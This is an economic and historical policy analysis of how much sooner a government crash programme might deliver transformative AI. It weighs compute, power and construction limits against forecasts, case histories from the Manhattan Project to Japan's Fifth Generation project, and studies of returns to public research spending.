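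According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre in November 2026 is the 1,037-megawatt site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. A 7.4 GW project would be about seven times as large. An 18.5 GW project would need about twice the planned capacity of the five largest sites now under way, most of which are due for completion in 2028. Berg and Ho thought that 8.8 GW of new gas-fired plants due in 2027 could supply the project, and that the government could use emergency powers to take electricity from nearby stations. That looks manageable for 7.4 GW, but the new gas plants would cover less than half of 18.5 GW.

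The project could reduce the problem by training across several sites. Berg and Ho considered a single site only because it is the hardest case. The project could also train for longer. A nine-month run would need about 10 million chips and 7 GW for the same number of operations, but it would finish almost six months later. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A power shortage would therefore probably shorten the project's lead by months without eliminating it.

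Construction time is a harder limit for a project that has not started. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large American data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips, not counting early planning and land permits. At that pace, a new site approved now would open in late 2028 at the earliest. Some projects move faster, and the first phase of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had power in 13 months. Berg and Ho's date of late 2027 was plausible for a project that began when they wrote, but a project that starts now and relies on new buildings could not meet it.

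This also suggests that faster permits and grid connections would be a cheaper way to save time. If they cut three months from every construction schedule, new computing capacity would arrive three months sooner, provided the chips were ready. That is slightly more than the 2.5 months gained by spending an extra $244 billion a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend similar priorities, and advise governments against spending scarce public money on subsidies for such a profitable industry.

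### Chips, prices and the order of experiments

The total number of chips now looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2025. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of that year, and the stock had tripled in twelve months. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects 100 million by the end of 2027, in which case Berg and Ho's 27 million would be about a quarter of the world's supply. But the government would have to obtain the chips from their present owners. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of all AI computing power, and they have customers for it.

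Crowding out would shrink the gain from buying additional chips. The cost of renting AI chips has risen by about 30 per cent this year, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the extra $244 billion raised the price of all AI hardware by 10 per cent, the gain would drop from 2.5 months to 1.7. A price rise of one third would eliminate the gain, and the government would own more chips only because companies owned fewer.

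A war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, is both a reason to start such a project and a threat to it. Berg and Ho acknowledge that Nvidia might then be unable to supply the hardware. Pooling existing chips would still work because they are already in the United States. It would save more time than in peacetime, because private compute would also grow more slowly. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, a fourfold increase from pooling would save more than three years. Transformative AI would still arrive later than it would have without the war or the project.

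Some work also has to happen in sequence, however many chips there are. Developers normally increase the size of their training runs in steps, using smaller trial runs to find faults, because methods that work at one scale can fail at the next. Berg and Ho think this may partly explain why GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, took more time and human effort to train than expected. Going from Grok 4's scale to 2 × 10^29 FLOP is a 400-fold increase, or nearly four fivefold steps. If each step needed six months of testing, the whole increase would take 22 months.

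Merging the companies would also take time. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* points out that the leading laboratories follow different technical approaches, so somebody would have to choose between them, and that many of their researchers are not American citizens and might not be allowed to take part. A six-month reorganisation would cancel half of a twelve-month gain from pooling. Keeping several approaches going would be safer but would split up the chips the merger had brought together.

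### Why compute is only part of the wait

AI improves through better algorithms as well as larger training runs. Suppose capability depends on the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that efficiency improves by a factor of a each year whether or not there is a project. The formula becomes:

years gained = ln(m) / (ln(g) + ln(a))

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, accounting for this progress reduces the benefit of pooling from 12–14 months to six or seven, and Berg and Ho's estimate from two years to slightly more than one. Their project would still reach its level of compute two years early, but it would have to train with the algorithms of 2027 instead of those of 2029.

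The loss is smaller if the project also speeds up algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input to the ideas production function, so doubling the growth rate of compute eventually doubles the growth rate of algorithms as well. In their model, a project that permanently multiplied compute for both training and experiments would, after a delay, gain the full ln(m)/ln(g). A project that took chips away from experiments for a single giant run would get the smaller gain, and could slow progress on the algorithms needed for the next model.

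They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The model implies that the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth rate of compute. To check one part of the model, they compared AI systems of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training method stays nearly the same while compute varies. A single slope fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, although gains levelled off somewhat at the top. They do not regard two families as decisive evidence.

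Whitfill and colleagues then considered what would happen if private investment slowed. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in compute slows around 2028, they found that AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay was seven years. The dates are probably too late, since they extend a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. But the comparison suggests that public money might save more time if it prevents a slowdown than if it adds to private investment that is already growing quickly.

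Epoch AI expects the leading companies to use up most of the world's spare AI computing within a few years if they keep growing faster than the industry. After that, fourfold annual growth in computing would require total investment to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. An Apollo-sized budget would cover less than a quarter of the first year's increase.

Models of the wider economy add more steps between computing power and economic transformation. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links investment to computing power, computing power to the share of work that AI can do, and that share to economic output, some of which pays for more AI. It includes adjustment costs, so expanding very quickly buys less capacity per dollar. Automation in the model also depends on the computing power available to run AI systems, not just to train them. A project that spent its whole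 budget on one training run would therefore have too few chips to use the very capable AI it produced across the economy.

*GATE* has an optional setting in which investors ignore some of the spillovers from research, and a user could represent a national project as a correction for that. Even with this setting, a benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions in the model, and there are no rival companies or governments. The model also leaves out limits on training data and does not distinguish manual from mental tasks, so it is a weak guide to the timing of robotics.

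*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents an older model, which estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the estimate is about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Kannegieter reviewed the work with Davidson's encouragement and gave five arguments that the transition would take longer. If it takes three years or more, a project could bring its beginning forward by a year and its end by a different amount, so a claim of "a year sooner" needs to specify a milestone.

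### A year or two against the range of forecasts

Forecasters' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by far more time than a national project could save. In late October 2026, the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a displayed range of March 2028 to October 2036. The median had been October 2032 in late July, so it moved almost two years earlier in three months, as much as Berg and Ho's project would move the compute trend.

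Other groups expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating recent progress. If AGI is 24 years away, a project that pooled today's chips might not bring it sooner, because the obstacle is unlikely to be a chip shortage that one year's growth would fix.

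Forecasts also differ on whether the project will happen. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He wanted the project to win a race with China, prevent theft of the models, provide a clear chain of command and manage the dangers of superintelligence. Some of those aims would slow the work. For example, he imagines officials having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months to gain more confidence in its safety.

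The median Metaculus forecast for the launch of a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project is February 2028, close to Aschenbrenner's prediction. A year earlier, it was November 2027. If the project started in February 2028 and took two years to build its data centres, they would open about nine months before the median date for general AI. Pooling chips could help sooner, but the new data centres would have little time to make a difference.

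The same site gives an 11 per cent chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, got a higher estimate from a workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts. The participants gave a 34 per cent chance that a US government-led project would build and acquire the first AI able to speed up algorithmic research tenfold, assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by 2035. Their average 90 per cent interval ran from 11 to 61 per cent, and their answers barely changed after a group discussion.

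These are forecasts of who will build the technology. Nobody appears to have published paired forecasts of when AGI would arrive with and without a government project. Even the gap between two such forecasts might not show how much time the project would save, because governments are more likely to start a crash programme when AGI already looks close. Forecasters could therefore give an earlier date for the world with a project even if they thought the project would save no time.

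## Case histories of earlier crash programmes and computing plans

Without such paired forecasts, people argue from history, usually from the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which both reached their goals quickly. Governments later ran concentrated computing programmes, including two that aimed at thinking machines and did much worse.

### The Manhattan Project

The American government started the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build an atomic bomb, after scientists warned that Germany might be building one. The Army Corps of Engineers managed it. Nobody knew which fuel would be easier to produce, so the Corps built uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State. It also built a laboratory at Los Alamos to design the weapon. The project tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan the next month.

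The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The original estimate was about $148 million. Congressional leaders gave the War Department almost unlimited funding without knowing what the money was for.

No company had a use for an atomic bomb, so private firms would not have built one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, which gives some idea of how long another government might have taken. But Soviet spies had obtained American designs by then, so without the Manhattan Project the first bomb would probably have come later than 1949. The project therefore seems to have brought the atomic bomb forward by at least four years.

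The atomic bomb project benefited because much of the physics was already known. Scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and most of the remaining work was engineering on an enormous scale. The Fabius Maximus blog post *Could a new "Manhattan Project" produce radically new energy sources?* (2010) describes both the bomb and the Moon landing as narrow engineering projects whose underlying science was well developed. Officials paid for two bomb fuels because they could not tell which would work, so this one commentator's judgement is a little too simple for the bomb.

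### Apollo and its computer chips

Apollo's main goal was to land Americans on the Moon and bring them home safely. Congress agreed to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person into space. NASA ran the programme and was its only customer. It spent $19.4 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The first landing was in July 1969 and the last in December 1972.

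The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's peak spending at 0.4 per cent of GDP, half the share Berg and Ho used in their AI calculation. At the lower share, an Apollo-sized AI budget would save only about half as much time. Apollo accounted for $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in spending in the programme's peak year, so counting the whole agency would close only part of the gap in GDP share.

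Apollo probably brought the first crewed Moon landing forward by decades, because nobody else wanted one enough to pay for it. No company would have funded a landing, and no other country has put people on the Moon since.

Apollo may also have sped up the chip industry. Its guidance computer was one of the first to use integrated circuits, which put a whole electronic circuit on one piece of silicon. Apollo did not cause their invention. According to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*, engineers at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian start-up, were already finishing the industry's first family of chips when President Kennedy made his Moon speech in May 1961. There is dispute over how much Apollo's orders hastened mass production.

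The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which designed the Apollo guidance computer, chose chips for it in 1962. Its engineers first bought samples from several makers and built a trial computer, as the purchase orders in *Integrated Circuits in the Apollo Guidance Computer* show. Estimates of how many chips the programme used differ widely. According to a NASA web page, MIT had used about 60 per cent of all the chips available in the world by 1963. FedTech (2019) repeats a newspaper's figure of a million or more chips, 60 per cent of American output from 1962 to 1967. The Computer History Museum's *1962* gives a figure of only 200,000, at $20–30 each. Some of these figures may cover only the chips in finished computers, and others every chip bought for the programme.

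Even a million chips at those prices would have cost less than 0.2 per cent of Apollo's budget. If the orders did speed up the industry, the government could have had the same effect for far less by buying only the chips.

The Air Force, a second big customer, chose chips for its Minuteman II missile soon after NASA chose them for Apollo, and by 1965 the missile was using more of them than Apollo. FedTech (2018) quotes the writer Slomovic, who credits both decisions with moving chips into large-scale production. Without Apollo, manufacturers would still have had large orders for Minuteman, so Apollo alone may have saved only a year or two. Without either programme, the delay would probably have been longer, because the first commercial product to contain a chip, a hearing aid, did not go on sale until 1964.

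### When the money was similar but the goal was not

After the oil crisis of 1973, the American government spent $118 billion on energy research over 35 years, in 2008 dollars, almost as much as the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost together. Between 1975 and 1980 the programmes received about $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo's average. Most observers nevertheless regard the energy programmes as less successful.

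The Congressional Research Service attributes much of the difference to goals and customers. Energy researchers had to find sources that were clean, affordable and varied, and those aims sometimes conflicted. The results also had to appeal to private buyers. For example, the government set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large projects that industry considered too risky, but it closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. NASA, by contrast, did not have to sell its lunar modules or compete on price. AI is closer to energy in this respect, because its effects also depend on adoption by private users.

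### Japan's VLSI project

In the late 1970s the Japanese government supported research in an industry where private firms were already competing, which is closer to the position of AI today. In 1975 IBM, the American company that dominated computing, was rumoured to be planning a new line of machines built with very large-scale integration (VLSI), the technique of putting a very large number of components on one chip. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) doubted that Japan's computer makers could keep up.

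MITI persuaded five rivals, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba, to join a research project that ran from 1976 to 1980. *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) reports that it cost ¥72 billion, of which the government paid ¥30 billion. All five companies sent engineers to one shared laboratory for basic methods. They did most of the research in two other laboratories, each owned by a smaller group of the companies, where they could work on products. The project produced over 1,000 patents, but fewer than 20 per cent belonged to more than one company.

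By 1980 Japanese firms were world leaders in these chips. Ray attributes much of the project's success to technical targets that fitted the companies' own plans. The companies could see how they would sell the results.

The political scientist Daniel Okimoto, whom Ray quotes, thought the companies would probably have made the same advances anyway and that the project mainly hastened them, "a nontrivial but hardly revolutionary accomplishment". He did not say by how much, but the ideas production function gives a rough estimate. If the firms would have spent their ¥42 billion at the same pace without the project, public money multiplied research input by 1.7. With λ at 0.5, progress sped up by a factor of 1.3, so four years' work would otherwise have taken about 5.2 years, and the project would have saved about 15 months. Ray says the project allowed firms to double or even treble their potential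 spending on the relevant research, which would raise the saving to between 20 months and almost three years.

Those figures are based on the assumption that nothing else was helping, but the industry had a good deal of other support. Japan's tariff on chips was 12 per cent, twice the American rate, and the national telephone company favoured Japanese suppliers. American chip makers complained about both. A state-backed company had also spent years buying Japanese computers and renting them out cheaply. Nobody can say how well the research project would have done without this protection.

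The VLSI project was also largely catch-up. American firms had already shown which technical direction to take, and Okimoto found little in the project that advanced the frontier of knowledge, except perhaps in liquid crystal displays.

### The Fifth Generation project

Having caught up, MITI tried to lead with the Fifth Generation Computer project, which began in 1982. Its planners wanted machines that could understand speech, reason about problems and explain their conclusions. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They expected a special machine with 1,000 processors working in parallel to make this fast enough to be useful.

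The research took place at a new institute in Tokyo called ICOT. Eight companies lent it staff, about 100 people by 1990. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. The government paid all of it. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) reports that MITI had expected companies to contribute, but they declined, and only Mitsubishi Electric, which was going to build the hardware, seemed enthusiastic.

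When ICOT showed its results in 1992, its three largest machines had 256 processors each. By then the computer industry had moved in another direction. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a New York Times report from that June that the government was offering the software free to anyone, even foreigners. ICOT then got extra time, and its researchers spent part of it rewriting their programs to run on conventional computers.

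The planners had foreseen some of this but could not act on it. According to a Nature article cited by Ray, other approaches already looked more promising by the mid-1980s, including neural networks, which are the basis of today's AI models. But MITI had told the finance ministry that it would build a machine with about 1,000 processors, and it kept to that plan.

Companies refused to pay for the Fifth Generation project's research, so most of it would probably not have happened without the government. The project therefore had much more additionality than the VLSI project, but industry hardly used the research. A government that judges its programmes only by whether firms would have funded the same research would rate the Fifth Generation project above VLSI.

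Without the project, Japanese computing would probably have looked much the same. Cusumano noted that companies were already studying neural networks in their own laboratories, though he also thought the project might be diverting effort from more practical work. Visiting American experts were more impressed. They praised its software engineering and said Japanese researchers at least matched American ones in areas such as speech processing and language translation.

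Japan's Fifth Generation Project may have had its larger effect abroad. Ray reports that about 20 other national programmes followed its announcement. Britain's programme, Alvey, had a budget of £350 million, and its evaluators found that the country's information technology industry became less competitive while the programme ran. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considers the Japanese project's main impact outside Japan to be the change in how governments organised research. A national project can therefore affect how soon technology arrives worldwide by frightening other governments into spending, even if its own technology fails.

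### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

The United States was one of the countries that responded. Its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993 in pursuit of machine intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is a history of the programme based on interviews and whatever records were available. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, imagined the programme as a pyramid. Better tools and chips at the bottom would make better computer designs possible, these designs would support AI software, and machine intelligence would emerge at the top.

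DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought "technology base" would mean little to people outside computing, according to the Good Science Project. He wanted military uses with target dates, so DARPA promised an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army, according to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology. DARPA later held prize competitions for robotic vehicles.

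The programme never achieved machine intelligence. Its managers dropped the weak parts and continued the strong ones under the name "high performance computing". Cusumano thought in 1989 that progress towards its targets was slow except in parallel computers.

The book review *ARPA and SCI* suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature and that the bottlenecks may have been impossible to overcome at the time. If so, the same money would have achieved more ten or twenty years later. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding, and wonders what DARPA might have achieved by supporting networking instead of AI.

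Either view is hard to test, because there was no similar American AI field without DARPA support to compare against. The agency provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The book also describes long gaps between early research on speech recognition and successful products. Some benefits of Strategic Computing may therefore have appeared so long after 1993 that few people would have traced them back to it.

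### What separates the cases

| Programme | Cost at the time | Main user | What people knew at the start | Result | Likely outcome without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | Armed forces | The physics, but not how best to make the fuel | Bomb in 1945 | A bomb some years later, probably after 1949 |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $19.4 billion | NASA | Rockets could already reach orbit | Landing in 1969 | A landing decades later |
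| VLSI, 1976–80 | ¥72 billion, ¥30 billion of it public | The companies taking part | American firms had shown the way | Japanese firms among the world leaders by 1980 | The same chips, perhaps one to three years later |
| Fifth Generation, from 1982 | ¥54 billion | No committed buyer | Nobody had shown that the method would work | A quarter of the planned processors, little commercial use | Similar Japanese computers, less spending abroad |
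| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | $1 billion | Armed forces | Nobody had shown that the method would work | No machine intelligence, some useful parallel computing | Unclear |

The three successes all started from something people had good reason to think would work. Two of them were still at the frontier, since nobody had built an atomic bomb or landed on the Moon. This suggests a middle category between catch-up and open-ended research, in which scientists can predict that a machine will work but nobody has built it yet. The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing planners had no comparable theory of machine intelligence.

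A definite target was not enough for success. The Fifth Generation project aimed for 1,000 processors and Strategic Computing had dated military goals, but these were only substitutes for intelligence, which nobody could specify. ICOT could have built all the processors and still had a machine that few people wanted. A national AI project could make the same mistake by promising a certain amount of training compute. Strategic Computing also had a government customer, the armed forces, waiting for its results, and that was not enough either.

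The Manhattan Project could still have succeeded if one of its fuels had failed, whereas ICOT had committed itself to logic programming. MITI seems to have learned from this. For its next programme, Real World Computing, it planned to try several research strategies and choose between them partway through, much as Arrow had recommended in 1962.

The computing programmes were much smaller than Apollo. Strategic Computing cost $1 billion over ten years, while Apollo received three times that in 1966 alone. The failure of the computing programmes therefore does not show that a much larger one would have failed. But if the main limit on AI in the 1980s was the cost of computing, as its later history suggests, even an Apollo-sized budget could not have bought the chips of twenty years later.

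Which precedent fits AI now depends on how much science is still missing, and these cases cannot settle that. If larger versions of existing models are enough to produce transformative AI, a national project would resemble the Manhattan Project, with most of the difficulty in engineering, but if a new idea is needed, it would be more like Japan's Fifth Generation project.

However, public money brought the bomb and the Moon landing much sooner partly because there was almost no private money in either. AI already has a great deal of private money, so in this respect VLSI is a better precedent than either. Even there, the government added about 70 per cent to what the firms spent, whereas a Manhattan-sized budget would add 17 per cent to the big technology companies' capital spending.

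### Why five cases cannot prove the pattern

Five cases are too few to separate this many possible causes. The Manhattan Project and Apollo relied on known science and had a single customer, but they also had a frightening rival and very large budgets. Any of these factors, or some combination, could explain their success.

The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember famous successes. Ray and Cusumano together cover 14 computing projects that the Japanese government backed from 1962 onwards. Ray singles out two as successes: VLSI and the earlier New Series project, which helped Japanese firms match IBM's machines at prices 15 to 20 per cent lower. Several others produced something useful, such as technology for reading Japanese characters. But Cusumano calls two of the software projects complete failures, and IBM made the first hardware project obsolete by bringing out a new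 range of computers. MITI's Software Module Project in the 1970s produced almost nothing that customers wanted, and nobody proposes it as a model for AI.

Two clear successes out of 14 might still be a good return if they were valuable enough. But anyone who has heard only about VLSI will expect a much higher success rate. Ray thinks Western governments made roughly this mistake in the early 1980s, when they overestimated Japan's joint research and copied it without the conditions that had made it work.

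People also tend to redefine a programme's goals after it fails. The New York Times report on the Fifth Generation's disappointing end is datelined 4 June 1992. On the same date Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called the project an "outstanding success". He judged it by its technical achievements, and he had shared its leader's vision of logic-based computing since 1979. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, later wrote that the goal had never been industrial competitiveness, but basic research for the benefit of the international community. They have a point, since the IPSJ Computer Museum also lists an international contribution among the original aims. But MITI had asked companies for money, and it could hardly have expected them to fund research solely for the international community's benefit.

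Other defenders point to different benefits. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that the project helped knowledge spread, though they doubted that it was a model for future research. Treleaven thought that putting together the plan was the most valuable part. The New York Times noted that the project had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. These may all be real gains, but almost any large research project trains engineers and spreads some knowledge, so by this standard almost any programme would count as a success.

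Verdicts also change with time. In 1989 Cusumano expected Sigma, a Japanese project to spread good software tools, to help the industry because its aims were modest. Four years later Ray reported that its tools had hardly sold. Roland and Shiman found that DARPA veterans interviewed long afterwards disagreed about what Strategic Computing had been for and what it had achieved.

The hardest problem is that nobody observed what would have happened without these programmes, and better records would not solve it. Okimoto could only say that Japanese firms would "probably" have advanced anyway. A successful programme can also make later ones less useful for comparison. After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, so later bomb programmes were catching up and cannot show how long the first bomb would have taken without a crash programme.

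## Statistical studies of public research spending in the United States

Officials like to fund fields that are already about to advance, so when a funded field does well, the money may have caused the progress, or the field might have advanced without it. Economists cannot rerun history to find out, so they look for cases where public research money rose or fell for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. They have found such cases in wars, budget politics and quirks in the rules for scoring grant applications.

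### The wait between funding and productivity

The broadest study is *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, last revised December 2025). Fieldhouse and Mertens found 257 large changes between 1947 and 2019 in the budgets of the five agencies that provide about 90 per cent of federal research money. They judged from budget documents, committee reports and newspapers that Congress had made 46 of these changes because of the state of the economy, for example as part of a stimulus package. They excluded these 46 and used data from 1948 to 2021 to track productivity for 15 years after the rest.

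Fieldhouse and Mertens measure public research as a stock, the accumulated value of past spending minus depreciation. When extra civilian funding adds 1 per cent to this stock, business productivity eventually rises by about 0.2 per cent. The stock has averaged about 6 per cent of GDP, so a 1 per cent increase would be roughly $18 billion today. Some of the gain comes from schools, roads and power systems that state and local governments build over the same years. After allowing for these, they estimate the direct effect at 0.11 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.15.

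American productivity grew by 0.87 per cent a year between 2010 and 2021, so 0.2 per cent is a little under three months of growth and 0.11 per cent is six or seven weeks. The return on the money is excellent. In the paper's preferred estimate, each extra dollar of civilian research stock adds $1.71 a year to GDP, with an interval of $1.07 to $2.22. The paper cites an estimate of 55 cents for private research.

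The gains take a long time to appear, however:

| What increases | Years after Congress approves more civilian research money |
|---|---|
| Number of working researchers | 3 to 8 |
| New books on technology | 3 to 8 |
| Government research spending | Peaks after about 6 |
| Patents, weighted by their value | 7 to 13 |
| New doctorates in science and engineering | From 7 or 8, peaking at about 10 |
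| Business productivity | 8 to 15 |

Much of this lag occurs because agencies barely increase their spending in the first 18 months after Congress acts, rather than because discoveries take time. A crash programme could move faster, but perhaps not by much, since NASA's budget peaked in 1966, five years after President Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing.

The estimates depend heavily on the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the Cold War caused the biggest swings in research budgets. Without those years, the effect on productivity is only marginally significant. *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, a later paper by Fieldhouse and Mertens, estimates that fully funding the research increases Congress authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 would raise productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 per cent after seven years or more. That is equivalent to three to five and a half months of growth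 at the recent rate.

Evidence from medicine is narrower, but it comes closer to an experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, divides its budget among institutes that mostly deal with particular diseases. Committees organised by scientific subject score the applications. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of funding, depending on which committee and institute they go to. Azoulay, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used these differences to compare research areas that got more or less money by luck.

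Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million from the NIH led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology firms. Their 2015 draft had estimated 2.3. This is good evidence that public research leads firms to make inventions they would not otherwise have made at the time. It is weaker evidence of how much sooner those inventions came, because a firm might have made the same one a year later, and most patents are a long way from a usable medicine.

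### Contracts for war and for the Moon

During the Second World War, Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid firms and universities to work on military technologies such as radar. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on every invention the Office funded to compare places and technologies that received more money with those that received less. Places that received more developed clusters of inventors in the funded technologies, along with new high-tech firms and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s, long after the contracts had ended, apparently because inventors and firms attracted more inventors and firms.

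The war determined which technologies the government wanted, but officials chose who would develop them, and they had good reason to choose places that were already strong. Some of those places might have pulled ahead without the funding. Gross and Sampat also found that wartime research permanently shifted American invention as a whole towards the technologies the government had funded. Such a shift can speed up progress in radar or electronics without speeding up invention in general, because an engineer who moves into electronics stops working on something else.

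NASA also picked contractors that it expected to do well. To avoid this selection bias, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to identify which industries in which counties already had the skills that a space race would need. They then compared the growth of those industries with that of others from 1947 to 1992, using data on manufacturing in large urban counties.

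The favoured industries grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to the rest, according to an interview with Kantor and Whalley in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). But they found no measurable gains in other industries in the same county or in neighbouring counties. The space firms hired more people and produced more without becoming noticeably more productive, even by the early 1990s. Each dollar that NASA spent on contractors raised output by only about 30 cents. Kantor and Whalley (2023), a working paper, had put this figure at $1.60, so the newer estimate deserves less confidence than the lack of productivity spillovers, which they found in both versions.

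Kantor's explanation is that the space race combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas". That is disappointing for someone hoping for economic growth, but it is roughly what a government wants from such a programme if its aim is to get a particular machine sooner. A national robotics project could similarly bring a household robot forward by years without raising productivity in nearby factories.

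The two studies that cover NASA reach different conclusions about its wider effects. When Fieldhouse and Mertens looked only at changes in NASA's budget, they found the same eventual rise in productivity of about 0.2 per cent, though it took longer than for the other civilian agencies. The difference may arise because Kantor and Whalley's data exclude universities, NASA's own laboratories and everything outside manufacturing, and because their method would miss an improvement that reached every American factory equally. The missing universities probably explain little of the difference, because they accounted for only 1.7 per cent of NASA-related employment in 1965, compared with 90 per cent for private contractors.

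Fieldhouse and Mertens can detect a gain that spreads across the whole country, but they have only one space race to study, and it coincided with the building of the interstate highways and many other changes. Kantor and Whalley can compare many counties, so their evidence on whether contractors' neighbours benefited is more convincing. Neither study can rule out a large benefit from NASA that spread slowly and widely.

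### Whether public money draws in private money

Public research can also lead private firms to spend more of their own money on R&D, an effect called crowding in. A new discovery might give firms something worth developing, or a public contract might pay for equipment they can use in other projects. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War* with data on industries in OECD countries and on firms in France, so their results are not specifically about the United States.

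Moretti and colleagues used defence research because military budgets respond to wars and politics more than to the prospects of a particular industry. Some industries, such as aerospace, receive a much larger share of the military research budget than others. The researchers predicted how much defence money each industry would get and measured how private research responded to changes in that prediction. In their working paper, they reported that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led firms to increase their own research by 5 to 6 per cent. The extra private research also raised productivity.

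Firms in other countries responded too. When one government paid for more research in an industry, private research in the same industry rose abroad.

For the United States alone, Fieldhouse and Mertens found weaker crowding in. Each extra federal dollar of civilian research stock raised the private stock by at most 20 cents. Defence research raised it by as much as 85 cents after about five years, but the private stock later fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would have been. Firms may have done some research earlier than planned and then done less afterwards. If so, defence money did not add much to total private research.

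The estimates of American defence research's long-run effect on productivity ranged from negative to positive, with very wide margins of error. They do not show whether the research raises productivity, but they are not evidence that the effect is zero. Secrecy might weaken the effect, because other firms cannot use results they are not allowed to see. Defence money also goes mostly to developing products. By contrast, 34 cents of each federal dollar for civilian research goes to basic research, compared with 6 cents of each private research dollar. The high returns to civilian research therefore fit Arrow and Nelson's case for public funding of basic research.

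### Small grants and open calls

Smaller programmes allow cleaner comparisons. The US Department of Energy ranks small firms that apply for research grants and funds those above a cut-off. Firms just above and just below the cut-off should be almost identical apart from the grant. Howell compared these firms in *Financing Innovation* (2017) and found that an early-stage grant, typically about $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital (money from investors who buy stakes in young companies). Winners also obtained more patents and earned more revenue.

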